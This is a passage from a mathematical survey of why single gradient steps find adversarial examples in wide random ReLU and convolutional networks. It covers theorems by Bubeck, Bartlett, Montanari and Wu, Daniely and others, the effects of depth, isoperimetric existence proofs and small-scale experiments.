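| 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
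| 10,000 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Infinite | 1.1% | 3.4% |

Widening the network removes the 2/k term but leaves the 1/d term, so the error levels off at θ/π and only more inputs reduce it further. For a colour photograph with 150,000 input numbers, a step of length 1 has an error of 0.08 per cent in the wide limit.

The error also grows slowly with distance. A step as long as the input rotates the input by about 45 degrees, and the formula still gives three quarters of the linear prediction. Even far from x, the gradient predicts the output fairly well along its own direction, though poorly in most others.

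The Gaussian process leads to the same factor by another route. In the infinite-width limit, f(x+δ) and ∇f(x) are jointly Gaussian for each fixed δ, so the standard formula for conditional distributions applies. For δ perpendicular to x and short compared with it, the formula gives

f(x+δ) ≈ f(x) + (1 − θ/π) ∇f(x)·δ + noise

The noise has about the same variance as the remainder for a direction chosen without knowledge of the weights.

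This formula takes the gradient at x as given, so it still holds if the adversary chooses δ after seeing ∇f(x), provided the choice uses no other information about the network. In the limit, the network is therefore nearly linear along any short perturbation computed from the gradient alone, including the sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues. The calculation doesn't cover adversaries who inspect individual hidden units or compute gradients at several points.

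## Deeper networks: how switching in one layer affects the next

Most networks in use have several hidden layers, and a switch in an early layer changes the input of every later one. In wide random ReLU networks, a typical small perturbation does not cause a growing cascade of switches, although it could in principle. But each extra layer adds switches, and in very deep networks the linear prediction fails completely.

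A network with ℓ hidden layers of widths k_1, …, k_ℓ computes

f(x) = a·σ(W_ℓ σ(… σ(W_1 x)))

where σ applies the ReLU to every coordinate. The entries of W_i are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1/k_(i−1), with k_0 = d, and the output weights a have variance 1/k_ℓ. For ℓ = 1 this is the model of the earlier sections with Gaussian output weights.

Let D_i(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer i that is active at x and a 0 for every inactive one. Multiplying by it removes the inactive units, so the gradient, written as a row vector, is

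∇f(x) = a D_ℓ(x) W_ℓ ⋯ D_2(x) W_2 D_1(x) W_1

Inside a linear region, the matrices D_i are constant. Each ReLU layer halves the average squared length of the signal, so the output's variance and the gradient's average squared length are both 2^(−ℓ). This shared factor doesn't affect the output's sign or the length of the step needed to flip it.

### Networks that narrow at every layer

Daniely and Schacham proved the first theorem for several layers. It assumes a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before (k_(i+1)/k_i tends to zero as d grows). Under these assumptions, for any fixed input, gradient flow flips the sign of the output within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, with probability tending to 1. The theorem therefore also holds for most inputs drawn from any distribution.

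With x scaled to length √d, the output is at most √log d in size with high probability. The proof must therefore show that the gradient's length stays above some constant c throughout a ball of radius √(log d)/c. In a narrowing network, no weight matrix stretches a vector by more than a constant factor, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. Moving anywhere in the ball therefore changes each layer's vector of pre-activations by at most a constant times √log d, so the squared changes in the individual pre-activations add up to at most order log d.

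A unit is clearly active if its pre-activation at x exceeds a fixed positive threshold. Turning it off requires changing its pre-activation by at least that threshold, which uses up a fixed amount of the total. So only about log d clearly active units per layer can turn off, whichever perturbation the adversary picks. The proof starts with 40 per cent of each layer clearly active and needs just over 20 per cent to remain active.

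The other half of the proof shows that the units that stay on are enough to keep the gradient from becoming too small. When a unit turns off, the next weight matrix loses the corresponding column. Daniely and Schacham call a matrix with n columns (c₁, c₂)-surjective if, when any c₁n of its columns remain, it still maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of radius c₂. A Gaussian matrix with far more columns than rows has this property, with a failure probability exponentially small in n. For a layer of 100 units followed by one of 10, with half the columns left, the largest ball in that set has a radius of about 0.39. A product of t such matrices maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of radius c₂^t. The gradient is such a product with a single row, so it maps the unit ball onto the interval from −‖∇f‖ to ‖∇f‖, and ‖∇f‖ is therefore at least c₂^t.

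The theorem allows the last hidden layer to grow arbitrarily slowly, but this argument works only if that layer is much wider than log d. Otherwise, the lost units could make up the whole layer. Replacing √log d with a bound on the output that grows slowly enough removes this requirement. The method still depends on the narrowing, because a matrix with fewer columns left than rows cannot reach every direction. About half the columns are already missing at x itself, so the proof cannot handle two successive hidden layers of equal width.

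The result bounds the gradient's length from below but does not constrain its direction. It allows any number of units near their threshold to switch and inactive units to turn on, and the sets of active units at x and x+δ may overlap little. The bound is enough to analyze gradient flow but not a single straight step. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that their theorem holds even if the layers do not narrow.

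### Splitting the gradient change by layer

Bartlett and colleagues proved the conjecture for a wide range of widths at constant depth, and they proved that the gradient stays nearly constant, so that one step is enough. They begin by splitting the gradient change into one term per layer. Write D_i for the on/off pattern at x and D_i′ for the pattern at x+δ. With two hidden layers,

∇f(x) − ∇f(x+δ) = a (D_2 − D_2′) W_2 D_1′ W_1 + a D_2 W_2 (D_1 − D_1′) W_1

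One can check this by multiplying out, since the two mixed products cancel. With ℓ layers the same cancellation gives

∇f(x) − ∇f(x+δ) = Σ_j [a D_ℓ W_ℓ ⋯ D_(j+1) W_(j+1)] (D_j − D_j′) [W_j D_(j−1)′ W_(j−1) ⋯ D_1′ W_1]

The matrix in the middle of term j has non-zero entries only for the units of layer j that switch. The bracket on its left is the sensitivity of the output to layer j, evaluated at x. It doesn't depend on δ, which makes it much easier to prove a bound over all δ. The bracket on the right describes how layer j responds to the input at x+δ, after any switches in the layers below. Switching in one layer therefore changes both the right bracket in the next layer's term and which units of the next layer switch.

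### Coin flips in place of activation patterns

The coin-flip argument for one hidden layer carries over to any depth. Multiplying each row of W_1 by an independent random sign leaves the distribution of W_1 unchanged but turns each first-layer unit on or off at random. In the product for the gradient, the matching columns of W_2 absorb these signs, because the distribution of W_2 is also symmetric. The argument then repeats in the next layer. If a whole layer is inactive at x, all later pre-activations are zero, and Bartlett and colleagues use coin flips to decide whether those units are on or off as well. The proof also needs a stronger form of the lemma that allows any fixed changes to be added to the coin-flip pattern.

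The squared length of the gradient at x is therefore a product of independent factors, one for each layer. With ten layers of 1,000 units, the length varies by only about 11 per cent between networks. The gradient's direction remains uniformly random, so the predicted distance to a sign change has the same distribution for one hidden layer as for a hundred. Depth can protect a random network from the gradient step only by making the gradient change as the input moves.

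### The theorem for constant depth

Let k_min and k_max be the smallest and largest of the numbers d, k_1, …, k_ℓ. The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues assumes that

k_min ≥ (C ℓ log k_max)^(C′ℓ) log(1/γ)

for certain absolute constants C and C′. For any fixed non-zero input, with probability at least 1 − γ, a single gradient step then flips the sign of the output and leaves it at least as large in magnitude as before. The step's length is at most C″^ℓ √(log(1/γ)/d) times the length of the input. (The printed proof takes a step longer by a factor of log d, but a large constant would serve.)

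If all widths are powers of one another, the condition holds once d is large enough, so layers may widen and narrow in any order. The widest layer can be as large as exp(k_min^c), where c is proportional to 1/ℓ. For one hidden layer, Bubeck and colleagues allowed c = 0.24.

The ratio of output to gradient, which determines the linear prediction of the step length, doesn't depend on depth. The factor C″^ℓ, which seems to imply that deeper networks need much longer steps, arises because the proof bounds the output from above and the gradient from below separately, and each bound loses a constant factor per layer. With ten hidden layers, the proof guarantees a gradient length of at least 1/2,048, while the typical length is about 1/32.

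### Why the narrowest layer matters

As in the case of one hidden layer, the proof uses a net to get a bound that holds for every δ in a ball. The number of points in a net is exponential in the dimension of the set it covers. Suppose 784 inputs feed a layer of 100 units. A net over the inputs covers a 784-dimensional set, and a union bound over that net loosens the bound on sums over the 100 units by a factor of about √(784/100). Everything beyond that layer depends on the input only through the layer's 100 outputs, so a far smaller net over those outputs suffices there.

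Bartlett and colleagues therefore cut the network at its bottlenecks, the layers that are narrower than the input and every earlier layer. For 784 inputs and hidden layers of 1,000, 100, 500 and 50 units, the bottlenecks are the layers of 100 and 50. The proof uses a 784-dimensional net up to the first bottleneck, a 100-dimensional net from there to the second, and a 50-dimensional net for the output. Every layer in a segment has at least as many units as the segment's net has dimensions, so each layer contributes only a logarithmic factor. Between neighbouring points of a b-dimensional net, at most 4b units can switch in any layer of the segment, which generalises the single-layer bound of 4d.

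A bottleneck also makes the network more sensitive to a well-chosen perturbation. In the example, if W_1 fed directly into a layer of 100 units, it would map x, which has length 28, to a pre-activation vector of length about 10. A fixed perturbation of length 1 would shrink in the same proportion, so it would still be 1/28 as long as the signal. An adversary who knows W_1 can choose a perturbation that grows to length 1.36, about 1/7 the length of the signal. The proof therefore controls the gradient on a ball whose radius is √k_min divided by a power of ℓ log k_max, rather than √d.

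The proof then has two cases for each term of the decomposition. Let b be the width of the narrowest layer before layer j, counting the input as a layer.

- If layer j is at most (ℓ log k_max)^(20ℓ) times as wide as b, the squared-change argument of Daniely and Schacham limits how many units can switch. The output's sensitivity to layer j is a vector in a uniformly random direction, so a small group of units carries little of it, and the whole term is small.
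- If layer j is wider than that, the argument follows Bubeck and colleagues: Bernstein's inequality at each net point, and a separate bound for the few units that can switch between points. The extra work lies in the random matrices on either side of the switching units, and the coin-flip lemma handles those.

In the first case, a lower bound on length becomes a statement about direction. Daniely and Schacham counted only the clearly active units that can turn off. If we also count the units near their threshold, we can limit all switches, whether on or off.

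The version of the width condition that the proof uses has exponent 240ℓ:

k_min ≥ (C ℓ log k_max)^(240ℓ) log(1/γ)

For two hidden layers with a largest width of 10,000, and with C set to 1, the right-hand side is about 10^607. That exceeds k_max, so no such network can satisfy the condition. Since k_max can't be smaller than k_min, the smallest network that qualifies has about 10^1,890 inputs and as many units in each layer. The one-layer bound of Bubeck and colleagues required 10²³ inputs. The theorem describes behavior in the limit and doesn't apply to any network that fits in a computer, although its proof identifies the quantities that matter in smaller ones.

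### No upper limit on width

Montanari and Wu also extended their own theorem to several layers. Its conditions are:

- The number of hidden layers ℓ is fixed.
- The input dimension d and all widths k_1, …, k_ℓ tend to infinity, at any relative rates.
- The weights are independent Gaussian draws with the variances given above, and x is a fixed vector of length √d.
- The activation function meets the same conditions as in their Theorem 2.1 for one hidden layer.

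The conclusion is the same too: with suitable step sizes, which can grow as slowly as one likes, the step's relative length tends to zero and the probability of a sign change tends to 1. Different layers may have different activation functions. For ReLUs, the relative length of the step is, with probability at least 1 − γ, at most

(C|η|/√d) (1 + √log(1/γ))^(ℓ−1) (1 + log(1/γ)/√d) Π_j (1 + 1/√(γk_j))^(ℓ−j+1)

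where C depends on ℓ. Every factor after the first tends to a constant as the network grows.

The proof applies Gaussian conditioning once per layer. As with one hidden layer, the gradient step slightly shrinks each layer's pre-activations, pushes them along the direction in which the output is most sensitive to that layer, and adds fresh noise. Montanari and Wu show by induction that if the shrinkage and noise are negligible in one layer, they are negligible in the next, while the push stays of order 1. Switches in one layer contribute to the noise passed to the next, but for a fixed number of layers this contribution vanishes in the limit.

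This removes the limit on width, which Bartlett and colleagues had left as an open question, but only for the gradient's direction. The theorem gives no rate for the success probability, whereas Montanari and Wu prove an explicit bound for one hidden layer.

### All inputs drift towards one direction

Both theorems hold the depth fixed, and some limit on depth is unavoidable. To see why, follow the angle between two inputs through the network. If the vectors entering a very wide layer are separated by an angle θ, Cho and Saul's formula gives the angle θ′ between the vectors leaving it:

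cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π

Each layer reduces the angle θ between two inputs. Two opposite inputs are perpendicular after one layer, because no unit is active at both. Perpendicular inputs are 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two, 29 after ten and about 5 after a hundred. When θ is small, each layer reduces it by about θ²/(3π), so the angle between any two inputs is about 3π/ℓ after a large number ℓ of layers. As depth increases, the vectors for all inputs approach a single direction that depends on the weights.

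Switches therefore don't cascade through the layers. In a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 10,000 units, a perturbation of length 1 that doesn't depend on the weights switches 114 units in the first layer on average. The vectors entering the second layer are separated by a slightly smaller angle than the inputs were, so about 113 units switch there. The first layer's switches contribute to this decrease in angle, since the formula would leave the angle unchanged if no unit switched.

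Bartlett and colleagues used the angle map to prove a converse to their main theorem. Let every hidden layer have the same width k, let the depth ℓ be at least d³, and let k lie between (ℓd)^20 and exp(√ℓ). For large enough d, with probability at least 0.9, all inputs x and y of equal length satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C √(log(d)/d) |f(x)|

The network multiplies the length of its input by a random constant, and almost nothing else about the input affects the output. The output has the same sign for every non-zero input, so there are no adversarial perturbations of any length.

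The coin-flip lemma applies to this network too. The ratio of the network's gradient length to its output at x is the same as in a network with one hidden layer, so the linear prediction still puts a sign change at a distance of about 1. Here the prediction is wrong for every input. The output and gradient at x are both typical, so the third premise, that the gradient is steady, must be the one that fails. The output of such a network is nearly constant, with many small, steep ripples.

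Like the main theorem, this one is asymptotic. With 784 inputs, it requires 480 million layers of at least 10^231 units each. The depth of d³ comes from a loose step in the proof. A recursion in the proof shows that the distance between the images of two inputs falls to about 2,000/ℓ at layer ℓ, which seems to be enough for a nearly constant output at any depth much greater than d. Montanari and Wu cite the result as an example with exponential depth and conclude that subexponential depth is a necessary condition for general random networks. The result needs only polynomial depth, so it is a stronger example than they describe.

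*Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) treats the same drift as a practical problem, since a network that starts as a constant function cannot distinguish its inputs. One remedy it describes is to replace the ReLU with a "leaky" version that passes on a depth-dependent fraction of each negative value. The angle between two inputs then settles at a useful size. A leaky ReLU is closer to linear, so by the reasoning here it should also help the gradient step.

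### A heuristic estimate between the two extremes

The infinite-width limit gives a rough idea of what happens at intermediate depths. In that limit a deep network is again a Gaussian process, and applying the angle map once per layer gives its covariance. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, write the map in terms of t = cos θ and note that its derivative is 1 − θ/π. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole covariance is a product of such factors, and this product is the average inner product of the gradients at x and x+δ, relative to their squared length:

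∇f(x)·∇f(x+δ) ≈ ‖∇f(x)‖² (1 − θ_0/π)(1 − θ_1/π) ⋯ (1 − θ_(ℓ−1)/π)

Here θ_0 is the angle between x and x+δ, and θ_j is the angle between the corresponding vectors after j layers. Each factor is the share of a layer's units that don't switch. The product is also the fraction of the linear term that a gradient step produces, as 1 − θ/π was for one hidden layer.

This is a heuristic. It sends all widths to infinity before anything else, it carries no error bound, and it ignores bottlenecks, which make the gradient step turn the hidden vectors further than the input angle suggests. For small θ_0, the product is close to (1 + ℓθ_0/(3π))^(−3). With 784 inputs, that gives:

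| Hidden layers | Relative gradient change, step of length 1 | Share of linear term delivered, length 1 | Share delivered, length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | 26% | 97% | 90% |
| 10 | 46% | 89% | 72% |
| 30 | 74% | 72% | 42% |
| 100 | 111% | 38% | 10% |

At ten layers the linear account still works fairly well, and the adversary needs a step perhaps 15 per cent longer than predicted. At a hundred layers, a step of length 3 changes the output less than a step of length 1, because the output has started to return towards its original value. Under this estimate, the largest change a single gradient step can make is about 1.4√d/ℓ times the length of the gradient. From around 60 layers, this is too small for the attack to succeed on half of all random networks with 784 inputs. For a colour photograph with 150,000 input numbers, this happens at about 800 layers.

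Other attacks can't do much better in the same limit. In a deep network with ℓ layers, the outputs at two inputs of equal length typically differ by at most about 3π/ℓ times their size. The largest difference over the whole d-dimensional sphere is greater by a factor of about √d, up to a logarithmic factor. If ℓ is much greater than √d, the output therefore has the same sign everywhere on the sphere, and no attack can change it. Networks would then go from being defeated by one gradient step to having no adversarial perturbations at a depth of about √d.

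De Palma and colleagues prove a result that supports the linear picture at fixed depth. They consider inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 and ask how many signs an adversary must flip to change the classification. Within the Gaussian process approximation, and without biases, the smallest number is about

(|f(x)|/(2s)) √(d/log d)

where s is the standard deviation of the output. This averages about four flips for 784 coordinates, and it doesn't depend on the number of layers. The gradient leads to the same formula. Its coordinates are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation s/√d, the few largest are about √log d times that size, and flipping a coordinate moves it by 2. Dividing |f(x)| by the resulting change per flip reproduces the expression, including its constant. The adversary who searches every combination of flips gains nothing, to leading order, over one who reads the largest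 coordinates off the gradient.

### What is unknown between constant and polynomial depth

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues allows the depth ℓ to grow, but only to the order of log d/log log d because of its width condition. Their converse applies only from depth d³. They say they don't know how sensitivity to perturbations decreases between constant and polynomial depth. The √d estimate doesn't settle this, because it doesn't cover widths that grow only moderately with depth. In such networks, small random deviations from the angle map accumulate over many layers. The gradient's length also varies more between networks as depth increases, and the relative spread of its squared length is already of order 1 when the depth is a fifth of the width.

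Unlike the nearly constant network, a balanced deep network outputs each sign on a substantial share of inputs. For geometric reasons, it must have adversarial examples near most inputs. But Montanari and Wu suspect that a single gradient step would have trouble finding them, because the function becomes rougher with depth.

The infinite-width estimate suggests the opposite, at least when the network is balanced by subtracting its average output over the sphere of inputs of length √d. This subtraction leaves the gradient along the sphere unchanged but reduces the output's typical size to 6.7/ℓ times the original. The distance at which the linear approximation predicts a sign change therefore falls from about 1 to about 6.7/ℓ. In high dimension, the gradient changes little over so short a step. With 784 inputs, the step would produce about 93 per cent of the change predicted by the linear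 term at any large depth. No theorem confirms this for networks of finite width.

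## Convolutional networks, and existence proofs that do not use linearity

A small perturbation that flips the output's sign may exist even if the gradient does not point towards it. The proofs in the earlier sections showed both that the perturbation exists and that the gradient points towards it, because they followed the gradient to the sign change. A separate line of work proves only that the perturbation exists, using the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and no linear approximation. This work gave the first theorem for random convolutional networks.

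### Isoperimetry

On a high-dimensional sphere, any region that covers half the surface lies close to almost every point. Of all such regions, a half-sphere has the fewest points within a given distance of it (the isoperimetric inequality). In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) combine this inequality with a bound for the half-sphere to show that, on a sphere of radius √d, the share of points farther than r from any region covering half the surface is at most about 0.63 e^(−r²/2), however large d is.

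Suppose a classifier assigns each sign to half of the sphere. Then at least 68 per cent of inputs are within distance 1 of an input with the opposite sign, 95 per cent within distance 2 and 99.7 per cent within distance 3. In very wide ReLU networks, gradient steps of these lengths flip the sign for the same percentages of inputs. The percentages match because a linear classifier divides the sphere into two half-spheres, and no balanced classifier, even one with a curved boundary, keeps typical inputs farther from its boundary than a linear one does.

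The inequality gives no direction, however, since it concerns only the regions where the output is positive or negative. Take two perpendicular unit vectors w and u and the function

f(x) = w·x + 0.01 sin(1000 u·x)

The ripple moves the boundary of the linear classifier w·x by at most 0.01, so adversarial perturbations are as short as before. But it adds a vector along u, of length up to 10, to the gradient. A step of length 1 along the gradient typically changes the output by about 0.14, while the linear prediction is about 7. Montanari and Wu make the general point that isoperimetry explains why adversarial examples are common, but not why a gradient step finds them so easily.

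Isoperimetry has a further weakness as an account of trained classifiers, because real images don't spread evenly over a sphere. If a class has up to V times the uniform density, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues on the share of safe inputs grows by a factor of V. At r = 3, the bound becomes useless once V exceeds about 140. A class restricted to inputs whose component along one fixed direction exceeds 2.5 already exceeds that limit, although the component could be as large as 28 in 784 dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability on a set of small volume.

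Image classes do seem to be concentrated in this way. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same images at several resolutions and found that the volume each class occupies shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. This undermines the isoperimetric argument, yet attacks still became easier at higher resolution. They leave open whether the data or the networks cause this.

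### Existence for random convolutional networks

None of this affects a theorem in which the input is fixed and the network is random. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves such a theorem using the symmetry of the weights. Rotating a Gaussian weight matrix leaves its distribution unchanged, so one can draw a random network by first drawing the weights and then applying a random rotation to the first layer. Rotating the first layer has the same effect as rotating the input in the opposite direction. The fixed input therefore behaves like a random point on the sphere, and isoperimetry applies.

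A convolutional layer restricts the rotations one can use. Its input has c numbers, called channels, at each of n positions, such as the pixels of an image, so d = nc. The layer applies the same weights at every position, so the same rotation of the c channels must act at every position. Daniely therefore uses an isoperimetric inequality on the group of rotations in c dimensions. Write the input as a matrix X with c rows and n columns, and let ‖X‖ be the largest factor by which X stretches a vector. Changing the rotation moves the rotated input by at most ‖X‖ times the distance between the two rotations.

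The first theorem covers odd activation functions, for which ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), and an even number of channels. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), either f(x) = 0 or some input within a distance of

τ‖X‖/√(c − 2)

has the opposite sign. Only the first layer has to be random and convolutional. The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, provided they are independent of the first. This works because reversing the input reverses the output, and with an even number of channels this reversal is itself a rotation. Each sign therefore covers half of the rotated inputs, whatever the later layers do.

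‖X‖ lies between ‖x‖/√min(c, n) and ‖x‖, so the guaranteed distance is at most about τ‖x‖/√c. For an input with random entries and at least as many channels as positions, this distance is of order ‖x‖/√d, the benchmark for fully connected networks. A layer with a single position is fully connected, so the theorem also covers fully connected networks, and it does not require the narrowing layers that Daniely and Shacham assumed.

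This theorem does not help with a layer that reads the three colour channels of a photograph directly, because three is odd and √c is too small anyway. Cutting a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches gives 768 numbers per patch, which can serve as channels. For random pixel values and a success probability of 95 per cent, the distance is about 16, or 4 per cent of the input's length. In the worst case, when all patches are multiples of one another, it is 39 per cent of the input's length. Neighbouring patches of real photographs resemble each other, so the distance for a real photograph falls somewhere between these figures.

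### ReLU networks need not be balanced

ReLU is not an odd function, and very deep random ReLU networks can give every input the same sign. Daniely's second theorem therefore holds the depth constant. It assumes Gaussian weights, input vectors of equal length at all positions, and channel counts that grow faster than log(nc) in every layer. It sets no upper limit on width.

To prove that both signs occur often enough, Daniely takes about √log c random rotations of the input. The rotated inputs are far apart, and their hidden vectors stay at least a fixed distance apart through a constant number of layers. The random output weights turn these vectors into Gaussian outputs that are not too strongly correlated. As the number of outputs grows, their maximum tends to rise above zero and their minimum to fall below it, so with probability tending to 1, each sign occurs on at least a 1/log c fraction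 of the rotated inputs.

This argument converges very slowly. With 768 channels it uses only two rotated inputs, and using ten would require about 10^43 channels. Actual shallow networks are much better balanced than it guarantees. The angle formula for wide fully connected networks implies that the rarer sign covers at least 32 per cent of the sphere in half of all networks with one hidden layer. This figure falls to about 4 per cent with ten hidden layers and practically zero with a hundred.

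The small guaranteed share, 1/log c, makes the perturbation longer by a factor of order log c. Most of this increase can be avoided, because the same concentration inequality shows that a typical rotation lies within a distance of order √(log(1/p)/c) of any set with share p. Using this first and then bounding the deviation from the typical distance replaces the factor log c with an added term of order √(log log c).

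Neither theorem gives a way to find the perturbation. The proofs show only that some common rotation of the channels produces the opposite sign, which would also be true of a network with steep ripples like those in the example above.

The order ‖x‖/√d cannot be improved in general. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* proves, in the infinite-width limit, that the output of a random ReLU network does not change sign within about that distance, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers convolutional layers, connections that skip layers, and pooling, which sums the outputs at neighbouring positions. Pooling from 28 by 28 positions to 7 by 7 divides the guaranteed distance by 4. The constants are also loose. With 784 inputs, no pooling and a probability of 90 per cent, the guaranteed distance is only about 0.001. Moving in a direction chosen in advance is far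 safer. Without pooling, at least 90 per cent of networks keep the same sign when the input moves in such a direction by 6 per cent of its norm, whatever its dimension.

### Shared weights and the gradient step

Daniely and Mehalel returned to using the gradient, this time for convolutional networks. They study networks with a constant number of random convolutional layers followed by a fully connected output layer. For a fixed input whose coordinates are all at most 1 in magnitude, they prove that a single gradient step of length O(1) flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. Their proof verifies the three premises from earlier: the output is bounded, the gradient is large, and the gradient changes little near the input. Shared weights make the last two harder to prove.

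In a fully connected layer, every hidden unit has its own weight vector, so the pre-activations at a fixed input are independent. In a convolutional layer, units at every position share one set of weights, called a filter. If two patches of the image are identical, the filter's units at those patches have the same pre-activation and are either both active or both inactive. Reversing the sign of a filter reverses the sign of the pre-activation of every unit that uses it, so the coin-flip argument has one coin per channel instead of one per unit.

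The standard estimate for how far a Gaussian matrix stretches vectors also fails, because it assumes that the entries are independent. For example, a layer with 28 by 28 positions, 64 input and 64 output channels, and 3 by 3 filters can be written as a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. It has only 36,864 independent weights, which are repeated in shifted positions, and all other entries are zero.

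To bound the gradient's length, Daniely and Mehalel use the fact that units in different channels at the same position still have independent weights. Each layer therefore preserves a constant fraction of the length of a fixed vector, with a failure probability that is exponentially small in the number of channels. This must hold at all n positions, so the number of channels must exceed a constant multiple of log n. With their constants, one layer with 784 positions needs about 2,400 channels for a failure probability of 1 per cent.

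### Splitting the layer by frequency

The steady-gradient premise needs a bound on the layer's singular values, the factors by which its matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. A Fourier decomposition provides it. Any input to the layer is a sum of waves across the positions, each with its own frequency. Because a convolution treats all positions alike, it turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of the same frequency and only mixes the channels. The large matrix thus splits into n separate blocks, one per frequency, each with as many rows and columns as there are output and input channels. (This requires filters to wrap around at the edges of the image, a usual simplification.)

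In *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) proved that the layer's singular values are exactly those of all the blocks together, and used this to compute them quickly for trained networks. In *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds*, Pitas, Loukas and colleagues (2019) also used the structure of convolutions, to bound a network's error on new data. A layer's contribution to their bound depends on its filter size and channels but not on the image size.

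For random weights, the block at frequency χ is

(1/√s) Σ χ(g_i) W_i

where s is the number of positions a filter covers, W_i holds the weights for offset g_i, and χ(g_i) is a complex number of magnitude 1. The entries of each W_i are independent Gaussians with variance 1/c_in, where c_in is the number of input channels. Since the factors χ(g_i) have magnitude 1, the entries of the block are again independent, with the same total variance. The repeated weights have disappeared. Different blocks depend on the same weights, but a union bound over n frequencies doesn't need them to be independent.

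Within a block, the proof needs a net over at most 2c_in dimensions, which is 128 in the example above, while the layer's whole input has 50,176. The largest singular value of a block is typically about 1 + √(c_out/c_in), where c_out is the number of output channels. This is 2 in the example, and allowing for all 784 frequencies raises it to roughly 2.5. Adding up the contributions of the nine offsets, without the Fourier decomposition, would give a bound of about 6. The decomposition improves the bound only modestly for small filters, but the cruder bound grows with √s, so it is too loose to be useful for filters that cover much of the image.

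### Bounding the gradient change without a net over perturbations

Once the singular values are bounded, a perturbation of length r changes each layer's pre-activations by a vector of length at most a constant times r. If the activation's slope changes at a bounded rate, the slopes of all units in the layer also change by a vector of length of order r. Each slope change affects the gradient in proportion to the output's sensitivity to that unit. Because the output weights are random, no unit has a sensitivity above order √(log N/N), where N is the number of units in the last convolutional layer. The gradient change in one layer is therefore at most of order r√(log N/N), and a recursion over a constant number of layers multiplies this by another constant.

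This holds for every perturbation of length r at once, including the gradient step, and the only nets are those for the singular values. Applied to a fully connected network with one hidden layer, the same reasoning gives

‖∇f(x+δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ L‖W‖²r/√k

where L bounds the rate at which the slope changes. With 784 inputs, 10,000 hidden units, L = 1 and r = 1, the right side is about 0.21, compared with 3.6 from the net argument of Bubeck and colleagues. For the smoothed ReLU log(1 + e^t), L is 1/4 and the bound falls to 0.05, less than a tenth of the gradient's length. At this size, then, the steady-gradient premise is provable for a smooth activation.

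The convolutional theorem has much worse constants. For one convolutional layer with the same smoothed ReLU, shifted to pass through zero, it requires roughly 10^33 units in that layer and guarantees only that the step is shorter than about 30,000. These constants are so large mostly because the proof uses a lower bound of 0.0007 on the gradient and an upper bound of 30 on the singular values, both far from the typical values.

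### The missing ReLU case

The theorem assumes that the number of channels falls from layer to layer, which is more than its proof needs. This assumption keeps every singular value above 0.05, but the attack doesn't require that. The upper bound still holds if the number of channels at most doubles in each layer. Every layer must still have many more than log n channels, which excludes ordinary colour images as direct inputs.

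The activation must also have bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes the ReLU. A ReLU's slope jumps, so a small change in the pre-activations does not guarantee a small change in the slopes. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for ReLUs, which appears to still be open.

The earlier argument, which limits how many units switch by bounding the sum of squared changes, suggests a way to prove it. The expected number of units with pre-activations near zero is a sum over units, so calculating it does not require independence between positions. Combined with the bound on each unit's sensitivity, this seems to give a gradient change of order N^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors, when all layers have comparable numbers of units. The argument would not cover inputs with blank patches, such as the black margins around a handwritten digit, because every first-layer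 pre-activation there is exactly zero and an arbitrarily small perturbation can switch the units on.

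## Measurements on random networks, and what survives training

Bubeck and colleagues also tried the gradient step on random networks of ordinary size. They drew a random input x of length √d, initialised a network with k units in every hidden layer, and looked for the smallest |η| below 20 at which moving to x + η∇f(x) changed the sign of the output. They varied d, k and the number of hidden layers, from one to six. Each success rate comes from 100 networks with 100 inputs each, or 10,000 samples.

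With one hidden layer, all the samples flipped once d and k exceeded about 50. The uniform bound behind the theorem gives no useful guarantee below 10²³ inputs, so the attack works at sizes more than twenty orders of magnitude smaller than those the proof covers.

The success rate is a lenient measure, though. With one hidden layer, |η| = 20 means a step of length about 14, twice the length of an input with 50 coordinates, which is too large to be adversarial in any useful sense. The average of the smallest successful |η| is better evidence. It stayed roughly constant as d and k grew, and so did the gradient's length, so the length of the smallest successful step also stays roughly constant while the input's length grows as √d. The linear approximation predicts this, and it predicts an average |η| of about 1.1.

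Deeper networks behaved the same way, except that the sizes at which every sample flipped grew with the number of layers. This is consistent with the infinite-width estimate for deep networks, in which the largest output change one step can produce grows with √d and shrinks with depth.

### Gradient length before and after training

A network is vulnerable to first order if its gradient is long compared with its output. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculated the gradient's length at initialisation for almost any feedforward ReLU architecture, including convolutional ones. They assumed weights with mean zero and variance 2/m for a unit with m inputs, a common choice known as He initialisation. They also assumed that each ReLU is active half the time, independently of the weights. (For fully connected networks, the coin-flip argument of Bartlett and colleagues later justified this assumption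 at a fixed input.)

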